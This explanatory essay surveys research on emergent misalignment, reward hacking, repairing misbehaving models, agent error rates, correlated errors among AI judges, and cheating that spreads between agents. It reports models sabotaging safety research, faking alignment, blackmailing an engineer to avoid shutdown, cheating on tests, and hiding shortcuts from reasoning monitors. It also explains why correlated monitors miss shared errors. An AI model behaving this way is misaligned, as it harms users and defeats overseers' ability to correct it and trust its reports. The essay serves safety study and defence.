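Choosing the ten most effective features out of a thousand guarantees that some will look effective, and the search and the test used the same 44 prompts. The result has still held up fairly well. When Wang and colleagues searched using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100 features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced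 misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories of villains and domination.

A feature found in a misaligned model might be a result of the harmful training rather than the cause of the misalignment. To address this remaining doubt, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts persona directions before any harmful training and compares their effect with that of random directions.

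But the shared cause has several parts. Strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, whereas strengthening a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control and invading privacy, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. No model's mix of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature. Michaud and colleagues suspected that similarly overlapping skills lie behind ordinary prediction errors.

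### How little it took to reverse

A developer can repair such a model with little further training. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it on secure ones, in batches of four. After 35 steps, or about 140 examples, 0.1% of its answers on the 44 prompts were misaligned, all from one ambiguous case. Training on good health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after the same number of steps, even though the misalignment had come from insecure code.

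The patch generalised very well by the usual test, since examples about health removed malice from answers about money and politics. But the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice had mainly stopped the misbehaviour from spreading, and it left more of the original fault in place than the secure code did. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, though some had not returned to normal after 180 steps.

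Developers can also use the features to detect a change in the model before its answers show misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the 44 prompts. Misbehaviour became visible at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

### Models that learn to cheat

Few companies would deliberately train a chatbot on insecure code, but many accidentally reward cheating during training. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, an automatic grader typically runs tests on the model's code. The model may learn to score well by tampering with the tests or by writing code that handles only the tested cases, which researchers call reward hacking.

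In November 2025 MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, working with Redwood Research, reported that reward hacking can lead to much worse behaviour (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). They told a model about ways to cheat and trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic used for its real products. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and try to sabotage AI safety research, although it had not been rewarded for doing any of these things.

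The researchers first tried ordinary safety training on chat conversations. The model then behaved well in chats but continued to misbehave when it worked on tasks with tools. Three other remedies worked more broadly: stopping the cheating itself, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the third remedy, the model continued to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

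The third remedy is inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues present in *Inoculation Prompting* as a way to improve a model's behaviour when fixing the flawed training signal would be too expensive or impossible. It resembles the control used by Betley and others, in which training a model on insecure code that students requested for a class did it no harm. In both cases the model produces the same bad output, but the request gives an innocent explanation for it, so training is less likely to strengthen a malicious persona. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thinks the method sounds insane but generalises, because a model can learn what a behaviour looks like without adopting it, provided the training keeps the two distinct.

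How far reward hacking spreads seems to depend on the details. OpenAI's model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but Wang and colleagues found that it deceived more, invented more facts, sabotaged oversight more often and had a more active toxic persona than before. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, follows up Anthropic's study outside any company's product training. The researchers published their code and models so that others can check how much of the effect appears.

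### Training on the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to repair a failure that nobody had deliberately put into a model. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers used three such tests, which also gave the model chances to sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

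The researchers first tried the obvious fix of training on scenarios like the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of these scenarios, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had resisted the temptation to misbehave. A second version used transcripts from a model with extra instructions to be honest, open and respectful of rules. The researchers deleted the instructions before training and kept only the resulting transcripts, which contained more discussion of why the bad action was wrong. In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the model. The user asked for advice about a situation where breaking a rule would achieve something reasonable, and the model replied thoughtfully.

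| Data added in training | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | 1% |
| Ethical advice without the final rewrite | | 19% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the best test-like data, with about a 28th as much text. The resulting model also did better on a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios had not improved the audit results, even with the larger dataset. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the test useless as a warning while leaving most of the misbehaviour in place.

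Anthropic had used this patch in two released models. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because the two models differ in many ways, but its result is consistent with theirs. Patches for jailbreaks have also protected well against one strategy and poorly against others.

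The advice data's difference from the tests does not seem to explain its effect by itself. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to follow the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step (last row of the table), the advice differed just as much from the tests but achieved almost nothing. Good reasoning was not sufficient either, because test-like scenarios with reasoning barely helped on the audit. A broader repair seems to have needed both good reasoning and data unlike the tests.

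Training on well-behaved answers reduced misbehaviour further when the answers followed an instruction telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This is the reverse of inoculation, because the model learns to behave well despite an instruction that encourages misbehaviour.

### Stories about well-behaved machines

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Training might have rewarded it by accident, it might have carried over from some other part of training, or safety training might never have covered such situations. They favour the third. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chats, so in a task where the model acted alone with tools, it may have fallen back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had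 a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character.

The researchers therefore tried to change the underlying expectations. They trained models on invented documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs that behaved well, then on ordinary chats. In the best case the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not mention blackmail. This experiment had a different starting point from the one in the table. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the measure.

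The improvement continued to grow during further reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Adding descriptions of tools to chat-based safety training also helped a little, even though the model never needed the tools. These results are consistent with a gap in coverage, but they do not prove it. A remedy can work without acting on the original cause, as when inoculation stops misbehaviour from spreading without stopping the cheating. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

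Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The stories and advice had shown that broader repair is possible, but it was evidently not yet routine.

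The evidence is more encouraging for failures that already have good tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop repairs for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An agent would search the literature, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and try to improve its scores. The best repairs also worked on a benchmark held out from the search, in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These repairs beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

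These repairs plainly taught the models more than the answers to the test. But a repair for deception that also works on a second deception benchmark has generalised only within one kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic was seeking broader generalisation when it hoped that advice about ethics would prevent blackmail. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, where cheating tends to appear.

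### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

A patch can also make a failure harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any released model.

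During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If it took 100 shortcuts at the start, it would have mentioned 89 and left 11 unmentioned. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, it would have taken 126 at the end, mentioning 80 and leaving 46 unmentioned. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a 10% fall, even though the total had risen by 26% and the number left unmentioned had roughly quadrupled.

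In a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The comparison does not show that the penalty caused the extra cheating, since reinforcement learning often increases cheating anyway. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Inoculation, by contrast, left the cheating visible and prevented the damage that usually followed from it. A developer who judged the two changes by the number of openly admitted shortcuts would choose the wrong one. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the written record may become less useful even without any penalty.

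### Why damage may spread further than repair

OpenAI's experiments don't show the asymmetry. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o malicious on unrelated subjects, and training on good health advice then removed nearly all of the malice. The likeliest reason for the difference from the blackmail case is that this damage was recent and had a known source. GPT-4o had behaved well until shortly before, and training on almost any examples of good behaviour restored that behaviour. If blackmail came from a gap in safety training, the model had no earlier good behaviour in such situations to restore, and Anthropic had to teach it.

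The idea of competing characters may also explain why some good examples teach so little. Suppose that training works roughly like weighing evidence about which character is writing. Each example then multiplies the odds of character A over character B by

r = P(example | A) / P(example | B)

Suppose A behaves well everywhere and B behaves well only in scenes that look like tests. Let r be the probability that A gives a particular reply divided by the probability that B does. Both refuse to blackmail the engineer in a test-like scene, so r = 1, and 10,000 refusals leave the odds of A over B unchanged. A may be slightly more likely than B to explain why blackmail is wrong. If r = 1.01 for each such explanation, a thousand of them would multiply the odds by about 21,000. This fits the large gain from adding reasons to the training data, but it does not explain why reasoned refusals in test-like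 scenes did not help on the audit.

By the same logic, a few bad examples should outweigh many good ones, because a helpful assistant would almost never write a bad one. The mixed datasets give this little support, at least for code, where even a dataset with 75% insecure examples produced only mild misalignment.

Another possibility is that general malice is easier for a network to learn than a narrow exception. A model that gives bad advice only about cars has to learn both the bad advice and when not to give it. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule, and found no convincing case of a model that fitted the harmful examples equally well while behaving better elsewhere. They also found that harmful training shifted the network's activity in similar directions on the training examples and on unrelated questions. Training a model to behave well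 in a test scenario creates no such pressure to generalise if the model already behaves well in most other situations, because it then needs only a small correction.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful training may damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct and consistent, whereas the villain account holds that it moves the assistant towards a harmful character. The paper proposes an experiment that could distinguish the two, in which researchers would train a model on harmful data while forcing it to keep answering questionnaires in character as before. If the assistant still turned malicious, a shift towards a villain would be enough to cause the malice without any loss of that ability. The distinction matters for repair because suppressing one feature might reverse a shift but would not restore a lost ability.

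Part of the asymmetry may come from how researchers score the two effects. GPT-4o gave almost no malicious answers before the harmful training, so a rise to 5% on unrelated questions seems like a striking spread. If a repair lowered unrelated misbehaviour from 20% to 15%, a change of about the same size, most readers would conclude that it had failed to generalise.

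## Errors that recur within a run, across copies and across models

Some of a model's failures depend on how people use it, however well it was trained. When a model works on one task for hours, an early mistake can lead to later ones. Many copies running at once can all go wrong in the same way, and another model checking the results can miss an error because it would have made the same one.

### A half-life for agents

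An agent is a language model that works through a task step by step with little human direction, often using tools such as a code editor. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, however far it has got. The minutes are those a human would need for the work. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

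S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the length of task that it completes half the time.

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks, because doubling a task's length squares the success rate. It would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of 52 seconds, and each further tenfold cut in the failure rate would require tasks about ten times shorter.

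This curve would arise if a task consisted of many small subtasks that failed independently, and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. Ord tested it on results for 170 tasks, many of them in software, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and it fitted about as well as METR's own curve. METR had also found that the length of task that agents complete half the time was doubling every seven months. If the failure rate per minute is therefore halving every seven months, success on tasks of a fixed length gains a nine about every two years. This matches Karpathy's steady march of nines if work is measured in calendar time.

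### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

With a constant failure rate, the length an agent completes half the time should be about 3.1 times the length it completes 80% of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a ratio of 4 to 6. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that the hazard, the chance of failing per minute, probably isn't constant. The newer curve is

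S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

and the hazard falls during a task if k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. The table compares the two curves for a half-life of one hour, and adds a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | Easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 98% |
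| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 12.5% |

In the last column, the tasks of each length are split evenly between half-lives of four hours and 15 minutes. The hazard is constant within each task, but the column looks much more like the one for a falling hazard than the one for a constant hazard, because nearly all the successes at long lengths come from the easy tasks with the four-hour half-life. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no success curve of this general kind, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that stays constant or even rises within each task.

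Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which an agent's repeated runs on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Tasks of the same length therefore differ a lot in difficulty for an agent. Zhao's reanalysis found no evidence that the hazard falls as a task proceeds, and suggested that it rises for some leading models. But the reanalysis assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the corresponding steps of a short one.

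Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic and found that it did not hold. A small open model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task had 48 steps. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. It is therefore still unknown whether the hazard rises or falls within realistic tasks.

Agreement between runs is more useful than the shape of the curve for deciding what to patch. Suppose an agent succeeds on half its runs. If failures occur at random, three tries at a task will produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. If the agent always fails on the same half of its tasks, three tries are no better than one. Retrying then wastes money, but fixing the cause can make a task that always failed succeed every time.

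### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's errors depend on its earlier ones. Each model was given a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but the best model in the first experiment, with 32 billion weights, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have about a 50% chance of getting through 69.

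Accuracy on single turns fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They checked only whether the model added the latest number correctly, so a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn did not count as a new mistake. With an error-free record, models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the record rose.

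Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and argue that a model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models had mostly overcome the difficulty of long records but were still prone to self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In models that did not reason, deleting the earlier turns reduced it.

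Reasoning does not fully solve the problem, according to later work. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in context lowered performance by 10–20%. New attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors, even when the model had correctly recognized that the earlier attempt was wrong. One possible reason the two studies differ is that a failed attempt contains reasoning to imitate, whereas a wrong total is only a number.

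Agents recover from many of their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at pairs of errors in which the agent had recovered from the first. The agent also recovered from the second in 76.0% of pairs when both errors were of the same type, but in only 47.5% when they were of different types. The agents may have learned from the first recovery, or the repeated types of error may have been easier to recover from.

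The value of preventing self-conditioning depends on whether mistakes are fatal. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 5% afterwards. Over 100 steps, the average run will contain about 2.5 mistakes, and 37% of runs will contain none. A patch that kept the rate at 1% throughout would cut the number of mistakes by 59% but leave the share of flawless runs at 37%. Halving only the initial rate would cut mistakes by 41% but raise the share of flawless runs to 61%. The first patch is better if someone can easily correct each mistake, and the second is better if one mistake ruins the task.

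### The same wrong answer from different models

A fresh copy of a model doesn't have the earlier mistakes in its context, but it has the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) collected 24 independent answers to each problem from two small models. Between 40% and 78% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the test, repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. But on the programming tests, two answers counted as the same if they produced the same error message, even though different bugs can produce the same message.

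Models from different companies also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. Among 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

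Kim and colleagues found that two models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were similar in size. In the larger comparison, a shared company raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for these features, so the remaining errors of different models may overlap more as models improve.

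Models make the same errors partly because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

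The figures from Kim and colleagues also do not measure how often models fail together, because they include only questions that both models got wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed the same 5.2% of maths problems. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems, and some of those failures may reflect errors in the answer key. But if the figure is right, no system that chooses among these models' answers can exceed 94.8% accuracy on such problems. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs had a similar excess of joint failures.

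### Models that judge one another

Companies increasingly use one model to mark another's answers. If the two share a mistaken belief, the judge will mark the mistake as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

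where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. They had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key.

Goel and colleagues found that all nine models they used as judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and marks still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after they controlled for the marked models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes more similar to one another's.

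Judges from different companies can still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the usual formula, n judges with an average error correlation of ρ provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)·ρ) independent judges, which is 1.4 for these three.

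### What a second checker adds

Correlation quickly reduces the value of a second opinion. Suppose two checkers examine false claims, and the first wrongly accepts a share p₁ and the second a share p₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both accept as

p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁·(1 − p₁)·p₂·(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Take 10,000 false claims, a good checker that accepts 5% of them and a weaker one that accepts 10%. Alone, the good checker lets 500 through. The table shows what happens when a claim has to pass both.

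| Correlation of errors | False claims that pass both | Reduction from adding the weaker checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 246 | 51% |
| 0.56 | 416 | 17% |

Correlation also makes improving the checkers less effective. If both checkers become ten times as accurate and their errors are independent, the number of false claims that pass falls a hundredfold, from 50 to 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, it falls only about elevenfold, from 246 to 22, so the developer gains one nine of reliability instead of two.

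Choosing a checker from a different model family gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues read truth judgements from the internal activity of 15 open-weight models and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the activity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that groups of models selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, but the reduction was at most 4.3 per 100 questions.

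Shared errors can also make patching look more successful than it is. Suppose a developer uses the good checker to find failures in the weaker model, which accepts 1,000 of the 10,000 false claims. At a correlation of 0.3, the checker flags 754 of these errors and accepts the other 246. If the developer repairs everything flagged, the measured failure rate will be zero, although about a quarter of the errors remain. The same checker will not find them in further rounds of patching, but a human reviewer or a checker that makes different errors might.

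### Cheating that spreads between agents

Copies of a model may also influence each other while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each experiment with its design and predictions fixed in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit a particular test and to report any task they could not complete. Agents that made the faulty test pass had therefore cheated.

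Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented further cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

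Contagion is different from a common cause already present in every copy, and these experiments contain both. In the first round of the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated although the record was empty, so they had nobody to imitate. Vaid traced this to the statement in the instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that statement, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, and without it only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record did. The first-round agents cheated together because they had the same weights and had read the same statement. The rise to 94% is contagion, because it depended on what other agents had done.

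An outsider who saw only a burst of cheating could not tell whether the record or the model and task had caused it. Vaid separated these causes by keeping the model and task fixed and changing only the record. This makes the planted records better evidence than the results from networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Neighbours in a network also share a problem, and some problems may be easier to cheat on.

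The spread of cheating from one copy to another depends on a weakness that the copies share. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The teammate's code not only made cheating seem permitted but also showed agents a method that worked. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had the same kind of flaw, so the results do not show how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary use.

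When failures spread, the benefit of patching can be far from linear. Suppose ten agents cheat unprompted and each cheat leads to R more on average. If R is below 1, the total is 10/(1 − R), or 100 cheats at R = 0.9. Halving the number of unprompted cheats halves the total to 50, but halving R reduces it to about 18. If R is above 1, a single case can spread through the whole group, so even making unprompted cheating a hundred times rarer may only delay the spread. Testing agents one at a time would measure the unprompted rate but not R, much as testing cars one at a time would not have revealed the queue in the San Francisco blackout.

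Developers can also reduce R without retraining the model. When one teammate had cheated and the record did not label the code as accepted or rejected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. A warning was much less effective if the record already labeled the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

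Clearing the context removed most of the effect. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The habit was therefore mostly in the conversation, not in the weights. If a company trained its next model on the accepted work, the habit could enter the weights, and every new copy might start with it. Vaid leaves open whether this would happen.
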